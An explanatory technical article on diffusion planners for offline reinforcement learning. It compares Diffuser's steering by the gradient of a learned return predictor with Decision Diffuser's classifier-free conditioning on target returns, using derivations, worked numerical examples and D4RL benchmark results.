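# Reward-gradient and return-conditioned guidance in diffusion planners

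## Planning by sampling a trajectory from a diffusion model

A diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that chooses actions by generating a possible future with a diffusion model, the kind of model also used to generate images. It starts from random noise, refines the noise step by step into a sequence of future states (and often actions), then carries out the first action. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced diffusion models to planning with a system named Diffuser.

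A diffusion model on its own imitates both the good and bad behaviour in its training data, so the planner needs a way to steer it toward plans with high reward. Diffuser follows the gradient of a second network that predicts how much reward a plan will earn. Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, instead gives the diffusion model the desired reward as an input.

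### The decision problem

Picture a robot in a maze. Its *state* is its position and velocity, and its *action* is the force it applies during one time step. After each action the robot arrives in a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. Here the reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory*, written τ, is a sequence of states, or of states and actions, over a fixed number of time steps. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards discounted:

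R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return. With γ = 0.99, a robot that reaches the goal at step 50 gets a return of about 0.61, while one that reaches it at step 100 gets about 0.37.

Reinforcement learning looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. Ordinarily the learner finds it by trial and error. In *offline* reinforcement learning, as *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) describes it, the learner has only a fixed dataset of transitions recorded under some other policy. For the maze, the dataset might hold hours of the robot driving between random places, perhaps with no recording that runs from today's start to today's goal. But if one recording goes from A to B and another from B to C, a good learner can join them into a route from A to C. Fu and colleagues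 call this ability *stitching*.

The typical danger is distribution shift. A policy that differs from the recorded one leads the robot into situations that the recordings barely cover. The learner's estimates there are guesses, and it can't run new trials to find out which are wrong. One older approach learns a model of the maze's physics from the data, then uses an optimiser to search for the best action sequence. According to Janner and colleagues, powerful optimisers tend to exploit the learned model's errors, and the resulting plans look more like adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a network fail) than like good trajectories. They instead model whole trajectories directly, so that sampling from the model produces a plan.

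### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffuser and Decision Diffuser both use the training recipe of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by ruining the data on purpose. Take a recorded trajectory τ⁰ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, an array of independent random numbers of the same shape:

τⁱ = √(1 − σᵢ²) τ⁰ + σᵢ ε

The index i is the *noise level*. At level 1, the noise size σᵢ is close to 0 and the trajectory is nearly intact. At the highest level, N, σᵢ is close to 1 and almost nothing of the trajectory remains. Superscripts indicate noise levels, while subscripts on states and actions, as in sₜ and aₜ, indicate time steps within the plan.

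A neural network ε_θ then learns to recover the noise. Each training step draws a recorded trajectory, a noise level and some noise, mixes them by the formula above, shows the network the result along with the level, and adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error. The loss is the average of that error over all the draws:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, i)‖² ]

Nothing in this loss refers to reward.

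Predicting noise may seem an odd thing to want, but the prediction contains a direction. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state the relation compactly:

ε_θ(τⁱ, i) ≈ −σᵢ ∇ log pᵢ(τⁱ)

Here pᵢ is the probability density of trajectories at noise level i. Its log-gradient, ∇ log pᵢ, is called the *score* and points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy trajectory raises its log-probability fastest. The network therefore estimates the score up to a known factor. For example, suppose every recorded trajectory is the single number 2, and σᵢ = 0.6. The mixing formula scales the clean value down to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A noisy value of 2.2 must then contain noise of (2.2 − 1.6)/0.6 = 1, and the score is −1/0.6, or about −1.7. The negative sign means the value should fall toward 1.6, where the scaled data lie.

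With real data, many clean trajectories could have produced the same noisy one, and the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average noise across all of them. At high noise levels that average is imprecise, because it is hard to tell whether the noisy trajectory came from a route to the left or one to the right. As the noise decreases, the route becomes clear and only its details are uncertain.

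Sampling runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise τᴺ and, at each level from N down to 1, computes a slightly cleaner mean

μ = (τⁱ − (βᵢ/σᵢ) ε_θ(τⁱ, i)) / √(1 − βᵢ)

and then draws τⁱ⁻¹ from a Gaussian with mean μ and a small variance Σᵢ. The constant βᵢ is the variance of the noise that separates level i from level i − 1. Each step thus moves the trajectory a little way along the score and then jitters it, which, as Ho and colleagues point out, resembles Langevin dynamics, an older method of sampling by noisy gradient ascent. The last step leaves out the jitter. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels for images; Diffuser uses 20 for its running-robot tasks.

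Different starting noise gives different trajectories. The *unguided model* is sampled this way with no reward information, so it reproduces the mix of behaviour in its training data. In the maze, it produces plausible drives with no particular destination.

### From a sampled trajectory to an action

Diffuser represents a trajectory as a two-dimensional array, with each column holding the state and action at one time step, and denoises all the columns together. Janner and colleagues chose this over predicting states one after another because the right action can depend on later states. A robot's next state follows from its present state and action, but the right action at a junction depends on where the robot needs to be fifty steps later. A model that generates the early steps first cannot use that later position to choose them. Step-by-step prediction also feeds each error into the next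 prediction, so errors compound over a long plan.

Diffuser's network convolves along the time axis, so in a single denoising step each column depends only on nearby columns, both earlier and later. One step can therefore correct only local inconsistencies, such as a position that jumps further than the velocity allows. Over many steps, these corrections spread and make the whole plan coherent.

A plan must start from the robot's current state, so after every denoising step the planner overwrites the first state in the array with the observed one. The next denoising step adapts the neighbouring columns to it. If the planner overwrote the first state only once, at the end, there would be a jump between it and the rest of the plan, which would have formed around a different starting point. Decision Diffuser overwrites a short history of recent states instead of just one. For mazes, Diffuser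 also writes the goal position into the last state, and the model fills in the route between. This overwriting is the planning version of *inpainting*, in which an image model completes a picture around known pixels.

Diffuser takes the next action from the first column of the sampled plan. Decision Diffuser generates only states, so it passes the current state and the planned next one to an *inverse dynamics model*, a separate network that infers which action leads from one to the other. Ajay and colleagues prefer this because actions are often discrete, or jerky sequences of joint torques, and so harder to model than states. The robot executes the action and observes its new state, then the planner discards the rest of the plan and samples a new one. This loop, called *receding-horizon control*, keeps small prediction errors from accumulating but requires a full run of denoising for every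 action. To shorten that run, Janner and colleagues describe adding only a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On the Maze2D benchmark, Diffuser instead makes a single plan and follows it to the end, which matters when interpreting its scores.

Diffusion planners differ from *diffusion policies* in that they look ahead. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines diffusion policies as methods that use a diffusion model to generate only the current action.

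### The general form of steering

Overwriting can fix a start or a destination, but it cannot ask for a high return. For that, Janner and colleagues write the planner's target as a product:

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) h(τ)

Here p is the unguided model, h is a function that is large for desirable trajectories, and ∝ means that the product must still be rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that at a junction the unguided model turns left in 70% of its samples, goes straight in 20% and turns right in 10%, and that only the right turn leads to the goal. Let h be 20 for right turns and 1 for the rest. The weights become 70, 20 and 200, so the guided planner turns right about 69% of the time. A path through the wall, to which p assigns a probability of zero, stays at zero however large h is. So p keeps the plan realistic while h steers it toward the goal. Overwriting has the same form, with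 h equal to zero for every trajectory that misses the required state.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for a clean trajectory

∇ log p̃(τ) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log h(τ)

The first term is the score, which the denoising network already supplies, and steering adds the second term to it. Most sampling steps operate on noisy trajectories, for which the second term generally cannot be computed exactly, so planners approximate it.

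The two main approximations came from image generation. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) trained a classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to push samples toward a chosen class, which they called *classifier guidance*. Ho and Salimans removed the need for a classifier with *classifier-free guidance*, in which one network learns to denoise both with and without the class label, and the sampler amplifies the difference between its two predictions.

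### The benchmark tasks and their scores

Most comparisons of diffusion planners use D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and recorded datasets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each planner learns only from the recorded data and is then tested in the simulator. Five of D4RL's task groups are relevant here.

| Tasks | What the planner controls | Source of the recordings | Meaning of a score of 100 |
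|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | A ball that must reach a fixed goal in a maze | A hand-designed controller driving between random goals | The return of that controller |
| AntMaze | A four-legged robot in a similar maze, with reward only at the goal | A trained walking policy following planned waypoints | Estimated maximum |
| Kitchen | A robot arm that must complete four subtasks, such as opening a microwave | Human demonstrations | Estimated maximum |
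| Locomotion | Simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d) that must run | Agents at various stages of training | A fully trained reinforcement-learning agent |
| Adroit | A 24-jointed hand that twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball | Human demonstrations, a trained expert, or a mix of demonstrations and imitation | A policy cloned from the demonstrations, then improved by reinforcement learning |

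The *D4RL score* rescales the undiscounted return so that tasks with different rewards become roughly comparable:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

A score of 0 is the average return of an agent that acts at random. The meaning of 100 varies, as the last column shows. In Maze2D, 100 is the score of a controller that is not claimed to be optimal, so a planner can score well above 100. In AntMaze, the score is effectively the percentage of runs that reach the goal, and in Kitchen, each finished subtask is worth about 25 points.

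The dataset names also matter, because they identify the mixture of behavior that the unguided model imitates. For locomotion, "medium" data come from a half-trained agent, "medium-replay" data contain all the experience that agent collected up to that point, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert runs in equal amounts. According to Fu and colleagues, Kitchen has a "partial" set, in which some trajectories solve the whole task, and a "mixed" set, in which none do. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, reverse the two descriptions, so an argument that depends on which Kitchen dataset contains complete solutions needs care. The human Adroit data contain only 25 demonstrations per task.

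Fu and colleagues also set aside certain tasks for tuning. They worried that researchers who test settings in the simulator are using the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. Guidance strength, the multiplier on the steering term, is one such setting.

Younis and colleagues still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, but its original data depend on simulator software that is no longer maintained. They have regenerated its tasks on current software. The new data are not identical to the old, and the new version of Maze2D, the ball maze, changes both the task and the reference returns, so its scores cannot be compared with published Maze2D results.

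## Steering plans with the gradient of a learned return predictor

An optimiser that searches over a learned model of the physics tends to exploit the model's errors, for example by planning a path through a corner of the maze where the model wrongly lets the robot pass through the wall. According to Janner and colleagues, this is why many planners use only simple searches, such as trying random action sequences and keeping the best, or use value functions and policy gradients from methods that have no model. Diffuser follows a gradient toward higher return, but its sampling process keeps pulling the plan back toward the recorded trajectories.

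### From rewards to a shifted mean

The planner's target is the product p(τ)h(τ), and the function h still has to be chosen. Janner and colleagues choose it with *control as inference*, a device that replaces "find a plan with high reward" with "sample a plan, given that it was optimal". Each time step gets an imaginary yes-or-no variable Oₜ, its *optimality*, with probability

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

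A probability cannot exceed 1, so this definition works only if every reward is zero or negative. The maze's reward of 1 at the goal would give a "probability" of about 2.72. Subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this. A step at the goal is then optimal with probability 1, and any other step with probability 0.37. If all plans have the same number of steps, the subtraction lowers each plan's total reward by the same amount, so it cancels when the target is rescaled.

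The probability that all T steps are optimal is the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

p(O₁ = … = O_T = 1 | τ) = exp(r₁ + … + r_T) = exp(J(τ))

Here J(τ) is the plan's total reward. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of plans given that they are optimal is then

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) exp(J(τ))

*Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026), which uses Diffuser-style planning as a test case, gives the same target. Sampling from it differs from finding the best plan, because one extra unit of reward makes a plan only about 2.7 times as likely. A mediocre plan that is common in the recordings can therefore still be more likely than an excellent one that is rare. The guidance strength α adjusts the preference for high reward by changing the factor to exp(αJ(τ)), called an *exponential tilt*.

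Diffuser cannot draw from the tilted distribution in one go, because it builds a trajectory through many small Gaussian steps, each with a mean μ and a covariance Σ. It therefore tilts each step. If J is smooth, it looks like a straight slope over the small region that one step can reach:

αJ(τ) ≈ αJ(μ) + αgᵀ(τ − μ), where g = ∇J(μ)

Multiplying the step's Gaussian by the exponential of this expression adds a linear term to the Gaussian's quadratic exponent. Completing the square gives

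−½(τ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(τ − μ) + αgᵀ(τ − μ) = −½(τ − μ − αΣg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(τ − μ − αΣg) + constant

The right-hand side describes a Gaussian with the same covariance, but reward-gradient guidance has shifted its mean from μ to μ + αΣ∇J(μ).

### The planning loop

Janner and colleagues' algorithm takes the diffusion model, the guide J, the strength α and the covariances as inputs, and runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state s and fill a new plan τᴺ with Gaussian noise.
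2. At noise level i, starting from N, run the denoising network to get the mean μ.
3. Compute ∇J(μ) and draw τⁱ⁻¹ from a Gaussian with mean μ + αΣ∇J(μ) and covariance Σ.
4. Overwrite the plan's first state with s.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at each lower level until the plan is clean.
6. Execute the plan's first action, then return to step 1.

This loop differs from unguided sampling only in the gradient term in step 3. The gradient has one component for every number in the plan, so it can adjust a state thirty steps ahead as directly as the next action.

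Implementations differ from the published loop in ways that affect the results. In *Source code for ding.model.template.diffusion*, from the open-source reinforcement-learning library DI-engine, the planner takes the gradient at the noisy plan τⁱ, shifts that plan, restores the observed state and then denoises. This order suits a predictor trained on plans at noise level i, because τⁱ is still at that level while μ has already lost some of its noise. The code can also shift the plan several times per level, or switch the gradient off for the last few levels. Hugging Face's diffusion library includes another port of Diffuser, which uses two shifts per level to match the original implementation. A nominal strength of 0.1 therefore shifts the plan about twice as far per level as the published algorithm suggests.

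DI-engine can also generate a batch of guided plans, sort them by predicted return and execute the best one. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same combination. When such a planner scores well, the gradient or the sorting could be responsible.

### Training the two networks

The diffusion model trains on all the recordings, without rewards. For the locomotion tasks it learns to denoise stretches of 32 time steps.

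The return predictor J_φ is a separate network with weights φ. It takes a noisy trajectory and outputs a single number. Janner and colleagues build it from the first half of the diffusion model's network, followed by a layer that reduces everything to that number. It learns from the same recordings. Each training step draws a recorded stretch, looks up its return v, adds noise at a random level and adjusts φ to reduce the squared error. Shan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Diffuser*, write out the loss for their extension of Diffuser:

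L(φ) = E[ (J_φ(τⁱ, i) − v)² ]

The predictor has to learn from noisy trajectories because sampling needs its gradient at every noise level. A network trained only on clean trajectories would make unreliable predictions for nearly all of the inputs it receives during planning. At the highest noise levels, so little of the trajectory remains that the best prediction is close to the average return of the dataset, and the gradient is weak. The gradient becomes stronger as the noise falls. Training with squared error makes the network predict the average return of the clean trajectories that could have produced the noisy one, which is not exactly the quantity the derivation requires.

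The two networks share no weights, and Shan and colleagues prove that minimising the sum of their losses is the same as training each one separately. A new reward therefore requires training only a new predictor.

The choice of v also matters because a 32-step plan covers only a small part of a run. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a guide that counts only the rewards inside the plan. From the same starting state, one route collects slightly more reward within the plan, while another leads to a reward of 10 soon after the plan ends. The guide steers the plan toward the first route, even though the second is better. The paper proposes steering by *advantage* instead, which is the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average return from the same state.

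Shan and colleagues instead define v as the discounted reward from the start of the stretch to the end of the recording. This includes reward received after the stretch, but only what the recorded agent went on to earn, and a better agent might have earned more. Diffuser discounts its return predictions by 0.997 per step, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 74% of its value. Janner and colleagues found that the exact discount made little difference above 0.99.

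### One guided step in numbers

A robot moves along a line. Its state s is its position, and an action a moves it by a, so s₁ = s₀ + a₀. The reward at each step is −(s − 2)² − a², which favours being near position 2 and taking small actions. The robot is at position 0 and plans two steps, so the plan contains four numbers.

Suppose the denoising network returns the means in the table below halfway through sampling. The variance is 0.1 for every entry and α is 0.5, so each shift is 0.05 times the gradient. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses the exact reward formula instead of a learned predictor. It also leaves out the random jitter and ignores that noisy plans are scaled-down versions of clean ones.

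| Entry | Mean μ | Gradient of J | Shift | Guided mean | After restoring s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0.00 | 4.0 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| a₀ | 0.90 | −1.8 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| s₁ | 0.90 | 2.2 | +0.11 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| a₁ | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The plan's total reward rises from −6.27 to −5.84, but the plan is no longer physically consistent. An action of 0.81 takes the robot from 0 to 0.81, while the plan puts it at 1.01. The gradient is computed as if the four numbers could change independently, so part of the gain comes from planning more progress with less effort.

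The next denoising step can repair this because it corrects mismatches between neighbouring columns, but a large shift may leave a mismatch that the remaining steps cannot remove. To reduce such mismatches, *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning* (2026) trains a transition model on the same data and adds that model's gradient to the reward gradient, so the shift also favours plans whose states follow from their actions.

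The jitter in this step would have a standard deviation of 0.32, about three times the shift in s₁, so guidance has little effect in any one step. The effect builds up because the shifts tend to point the same way at every level, while the jitter's direction varies.

### How strength and variance set the push

A suitable value of α depends on the units of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α. Janner and colleagues used 0.1 for every task except the medium-expert Hopper dataset, where they used 0.0001. When they shortened the HalfCheetah plans from 32 steps to 4, they had to lower α to 0.001. In their comparison of planners, Lu and colleagues searched for a value between 0.001 and 10 for each task.

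The covariance Σ, in contrast, changes during sampling. DI-engine computes each entry's variance as

Σᵢ = βᵢ σᵢ₋₁² / σᵢ²

With Diffuser's 20 noise levels and cosine noise schedule, this gives about 0.99 at level 20, 0.12 at level 10 and 0.006 at level 2. At level 1 it is zero. If the gradient in the worked example were the same at every level, the shift in s₁ would be about 1.1 at level 20 and 0.006 at level 2.

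The derivation explains why the push should fade: Σ measures how much a step can still vary, and tilting a narrow Gaussian hardly moves it. Guidance can still affect which route the plan takes early on, but near the end the denoising network settles the details with almost no influence from guidance. A learned predictor offsets this pattern somewhat because its gradient is weakest at the highest noise levels.

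Other planners scale the gradient differently. Shan and colleagues add a multiple of it to the mean without the factor Σ, so a constant gradient shifts the mean as much at the end of sampling as at the start. Lu and colleagues subtract wσᵢ times the gradient from the predicted noise, where w is the guidance strength. In the sampling formula given earlier, that moves the mean by wβᵢ/√(1 − βᵢ) times the gradient. Like Σ, this factor shrinks as the noise falls, but at a different rate. A strength tuned for one of these rules does not carry over to another.

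### Which experiments test the gradient

In Diffuser's Maze2D experiments, the diffusion model filled in plans between a fixed start and goal without any return gradient. Its scores of 113.9, 121.5 and 123.0 on the small, medium and large mazes are evidence that it can produce a coherent route hundreds of steps long, but they don't test steering by predicted return. For block stacking, Janner and colleagues steered with a goal classifier and a rule about contact, again without a return predictor.

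Diffuser uses the return gradient on the locomotion tasks, where it averages 77.5, about level with the established offline methods in the same comparison. The comparison does not include an unguided version of Diffuser, so we cannot tell from it how much the gradient contributes to the score.

Lu and colleagues measured how much reward-gradient guidance improved their own planner on the Adroit hand tasks. Unguided sampling averaged 60.9 over eight datasets, and guidance raised the average to 62.0. The largest gain was on the expert data for hammering, from 105.7 to 110.4. No gain reached a full point on the four datasets that mix demonstrations with imitation data, although scores there had far more room to improve.

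Janner and colleagues also used Diffuser as a dynamics model inside *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), a conventional optimiser that tries many random variations of an action sequence, predicts where each one leads and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. The combination did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser works because it couples modelling with planning, as it was built to do, and not because its predictions are more accurate.

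The paper reports this test in a single sentence without scores, and the result could also be explained by the training data. Diffuser learned which states and actions occur together in the recordings, while MPPI needs predictions for random action sequences that no recorded agent would have tried. Failure on such sequences is weak evidence about Diffuser's accuracy on familiar ones. Either explanation is a reason to plan by sampling from the model rather than searching over its predictions.

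Conventional optimisers can do badly even when the model has no errors to exploit. On Maze2D, Janner and colleagues gave MPPI the maze's true physics, and it averaged 16.2 against Diffuser's 119.5. This is probably because the reward is sparse. Random variations of a plan rarely reach a goal hundreds of steps away, and until one does, they all have a return of zero.

### Adding hand-written rewards

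The gradient makes a clearer difference in a later planner for a four-legged robot. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, steer with a weighted sum of two rewards:

R(τ) = α_nn R_nn(τ) + α_an R_an(τ)

R_nn is a neural network, like Diffuser's return predictor, while R_an is a handwritten formula. A formula is enough when the plan already contains the relevant quantity, as with a penalty on the squared speed of the joints. The robot's measurements don't include its body height, so Huang and colleagues train a network for that on noisy stretches of movement.

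The planner first takes an ordinary denoising step, including its random noise, and then adds ηΣ∇R to the result, where η is the guidance strength. Next it clips any value that exceeds a hard limit, such as a maximum joint angle, and restores the current state at the start of the plan. It refines several plans in parallel this way and executes the one with the highest R.

Huang and colleagues switched these parts on and off separately in simulation, with 1,000 robots running for 3,000 steps. The table shows their penalties with clipping off. Lower is better, and each row has its own scale.

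| Objective | Reward type | One plan, no gradient | One plan, with gradient | Best of 100 plans, no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save energy | Learned | 0.825 | 0.519 | 0.626 |
| Keep balance | Hand-written | 0.768 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
| Limit joint speed | Hand-written | 0.973 | 0.762 | 0.743 |
| Limit joint acceleration | Hand-written | 0.349 | 0.267 | 0.254 |
| Keep rear legs extended | Hand-written | 0.484 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
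| Keep rear legs bent | Hand-written | 0.240 | 0.209 | 0.237 |

The gradient lowers the penalty on all six objectives, by between 13% and 39%. On four of them, a single guided plan beats the best of 100 unguided ones. Only the energy objective tests a learned predictor, since the other five have exact formulas. A robot could also save energy by tracking its commanded velocities poorly, so Huang and colleagues kept tracking within 97% of the unguided level.

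These objectives require a change in the style of a walk the model can already produce. That may be why the gradient helps more here than on the Adroit tasks, where success depends on long, precise manipulation.

On a physical robot, the energy reward cut battery use by 20%. The height reward lowered the robot's body from 25 to 18 centimetres while it walked, although the training data contained no transitions between the two heights.

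Steering still depends on a diffusion model that can plan reliable walking. Huang and colleagues first trained their model on recordings from one unchanging environment, and only 18% of its simulated runs succeeded at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second. They then ran the planner in simulations with varied friction, weight and motor strength, and retrained the diffusion model on the runs with the highest returns. The success rate rose to 99%. Because the retraining uses new trials selected by return, the method is no longer purely offline and the diffusion model now contains reward information.

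## Steering plans by conditioning on a target return

Decision Diffuser plans without a return predictor. Ajay and colleagues label each recorded trajectory with its return and train the diffusion model to denoise trajectories given their labels. To plan, they supply a high return as the label, and the model generates a trajectory to match.

### Why Decision Diffuser avoids value functions

Many offline reinforcement-learning methods learn a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. They train the estimate to match

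r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. This target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it. Ajay and colleagues point out that such *bootstrapping* becomes unstable when the estimate comes from a neural network and the data come from a different policy.

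Taking the maximum also causes problems offline, because the action with the highest estimated value is often one whose value the network overestimates. The recordings hardly cover such actions, and there are no new trials to correct the error.

Ajay and colleagues' criticism of steering with a return predictor only partly applies to Diffuser. They argue that this kind of steering would require a Q-function, and so a separate training procedure that relies heavily on bootstrapping. Diffuser trains its predictor by ordinary regression on recorded returns, without bootstrapping. The predictor can still overestimate the returns of unfamiliar plans, and its gradient moves plans toward higher predicted returns.

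Ajay and colleagues also expect a model trained to denoise with labels to generate better plans on request than an unguided model steered afterwards by a separate network.

### Training with and without labels

The label y is a trajectory's return, which Ajay and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. For instance, if returns in a dataset run from 0 to 400, a trajectory that earned 300 could get the label 0.75.

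Training follows the usual recipe of adding noise and predicting it, except that the network also receives the label. With probability 0.25, training replaces the label with an empty value, ∅. Writing y′ for whatever the network receives, the loss is

L(θ, ψ) = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(τⁱ, y′, i)‖² ] + E[ ‖a − f_ψ(s, s′)‖² ]

The second term trains the inverse dynamics model f_ψ on single transitions, in which action a leads from state s to state s′. This model shares no weights with the denoising network, so the two could be trained separately just as well.

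Dropping labels lets one network learn both return-conditioned and unguided predictions. As before, the network learns to predict the average noise across all the clean trajectories that fit its inputs. Given a label of 0.9, the average covers only trajectories with a return of 0.9. It covers all trajectories when the label is ∅, as in an unguided model. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) notes that the result for ∅ depends on dropping labels independently of the data. If training dropped the labels of poor trajectories more often, the predictions for ∅ would lean toward poor behaviour.

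The network turns a real label into a vector of 128 numbers and passes it to every layer along with the noise level. For the empty value ∅, it sets all 128 numbers to zero. This differs from a return of 0, which is a real label that corresponds to the worst behaviour in the data.

The exact dropping rate may not matter much. In their image experiments, Ho and Salimans found rates of 0.1 and 0.2 about equally good and 0.5 consistently worse. They concluded that the unlabelled task needs only a small part of the network's capacity.

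### Amplifying the effect of the label

At each sampling step, the planner runs the network twice on the same noisy plan, once with the target return y = 1 and once with ∅. It then combines the two predictions:

ε̂ = ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i) + ω [ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)]

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction due to the label, and the guidance strength ω scales it. The combined prediction ε̂ then replaces the ordinary one in the formula for the next mean.

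Bayes' rule shows why the bracket steers like a gradient. For a fixed label, the probability that a noisy plan has that label satisfies

p(y | τⁱ) ∝ p(τⁱ | y) / p(τⁱ)

Taking the log-gradient of both sides turns the ratio into a difference of two scores, and each score is a noise prediction divided by −σᵢ. So

∇ log p(y | τⁱ) ≈ −[ε_θ(τⁱ, y, i) − ε_θ(τⁱ, ∅, i)] / σᵢ

The left-hand side is the gradient of a classifier that judges how likely a noisy plan is to have the return y. Nobody trains this classifier, so Ho and Salimans call it *implicit*. Substituting it into the sampling rule gives a combined score of

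∇ log p(τⁱ) + ω ∇ log p(y | τⁱ)

which has the same form as steering with a separate network. The match is exact only for perfect predictions. Ho and Salimans stress that the difference between two outputs of an ordinary neural network is in general not the gradient of any function, so a real sampler follows directions that no classifier would produce.

At ω = 0 the label has no effect and the planner imitates the whole dataset. At ω = 1 the two unlabelled terms cancel, so the planner simply conditions on the target return. Above 1, the label shifts the prediction further than it does at ω = 1, and plans become less varied. Ajay and colleagues use 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the task.

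Ho and Salimans write the strength as w = ω − 1, so no guidance (w = 0) is ω = 1 here. In their image experiments, samples best matched the distribution of real images at ω between 1.1 and 1.3, while a score that is higher for easily recognisable images kept rising up to ω = 5, the strongest setting they tried.

### One conditioned step in numbers

Suppose a plan is a single number, the robot's final position. Half the recordings end on the left at −1 with a return of 0, and the other half end on the right at +1 with a return of 1. At the current noise level, σᵢ is 0.8, so clean positions are multiplied by 0.6. The noisy plan is at 0.3.

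If the plan came from the right, its noise must be (0.3 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.375, which is the prediction for y = 1. If it came from the left, the noise must be (0.3 + 0.6)/0.8 = 1.125. The right is more likely because 0.3 is nearer to 0.6 than to −0.6. Its probability is 64%, and the left's is 36%. The prediction for ∅ is the average of the two noise values weighted by these probabilities, or 0.17.

The bracket is therefore about −0.54. Dividing by −0.8 gives 0.68, which is exactly the rate at which the log-probability of "right" increases with the noisy position. The table shows the resulting step for βᵢ = 0.1, without the random jitter. Its third column gives the clean position that each noise prediction implies.

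| ω | Combined noise prediction | Implied clean position | Mean after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.294 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 1.00 | 0.366 |
| 1.4 | −0.59 | 1.29 | 0.394 |
| 1.8 | −0.81 | 1.58 | 0.423 |

With ω = 1, the step heads for the recorded position on the right, but with ω = 1.4 it heads for 1.29, where no recording ends. The overshoot disappears in this example because the predictions with and without the label agree once the noise has fallen and the plan is clearly on the right. The bracket then shrinks to almost nothing, and the plan settles at 1.

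### The planning loop

Decision Diffuser's algorithm runs as follows:

1. Observe the current state and add it to a history of the last 20 states.
2. Fill a new plan with Gaussian noise.
3. At each noise level, from the highest to the lowest, overwrite the start of the plan with the history, compute ε̂ from the two predictions, and draw the next, slightly cleaner plan.
4. Take the current state and the next one from the finished plan, and use the inverse dynamics model to infer the action between them.
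5. Execute that action, then return to step 1.

On the locomotion tasks, a plan has 100 states. Once the history is full, it takes up 20 of them and leaves 80 for the future. *Muninn* (2026), which speeds up diffusion planners, also uses state-only plans, label dropping and an inverse dynamics model in its Decision Diffuser baseline.

The loop is slow because, with 100 noise levels and two predictions at each, one action requires 200 runs of the network. Ajay and colleagues measured 1.26 seconds per action on Hopper. Starting from a partly noised version of the previous plan cut this to 0.48 seconds with 40 denoising steps and no loss of performance. With 5 steps, an action took 0.06 seconds and performance fell by less than 20%.

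The case for planning only states rests on a block-pushing experiment in which Ajay and colleagues compared Decision Diffuser with a version that also generates actions. When actions were smooth changes in the gripper's position, the two succeeded in 87.8% and 87.3% of runs. When actions were jerky joint torques, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 84.7% of runs and the other version in 71.8%. Lu and colleagues similarly found, with their own planner, that predicting actions separately made little difference in Maze2D but helped considerably in Kitchen and AntMaze, where the robots have more joints to control.

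Because states are planned separately from actions, a plan can include a state that no action could reach from the current one, and the inverse dynamics model will still return an action. Ajay and colleagues warn that the model's predictions can be wrong for pairs of states unlike those in the recordings.

### Why plain conditioning was not enough

The simplest version of the method would set ω to 1. Ajay and colleagues reject this, arguing that most of the recordings are suboptimal and would "pollute" the conditional model. A perfect conditional model, conditioned on a return of 1, would generate only trajectories that earned 1, so the pollution must come from imperfect learning. Few recordings have labels close to 1, and the network uses the same weights for every label, so what it learns from lower labels probably affects its plans for the highest one. Raising ω pushes the plan away from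 the average behaviour that the two predictions share.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, give a more formal argument for a strength above 1. They guide a diffusion policy rather than a planner, and label actions as good or bad instead of using returns. They prove that reweighting the recorded policy by the probability of the "good" label, raised to any power ω ≥ 0, does not lower the expected return if that probability never falls as an action's advantage rises. In their experiments, increasing ω improved performance up to a limit, and they used the same trained network for every value of ω.

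This supports the general idea, but the proof doesn't cover Decision Diffuser, which is conditioned on one exact return over a whole trajectory. In their offline experiments, Frans and colleagues also compute advantages from a learned value function, which Ajay and colleagues set out to avoid.

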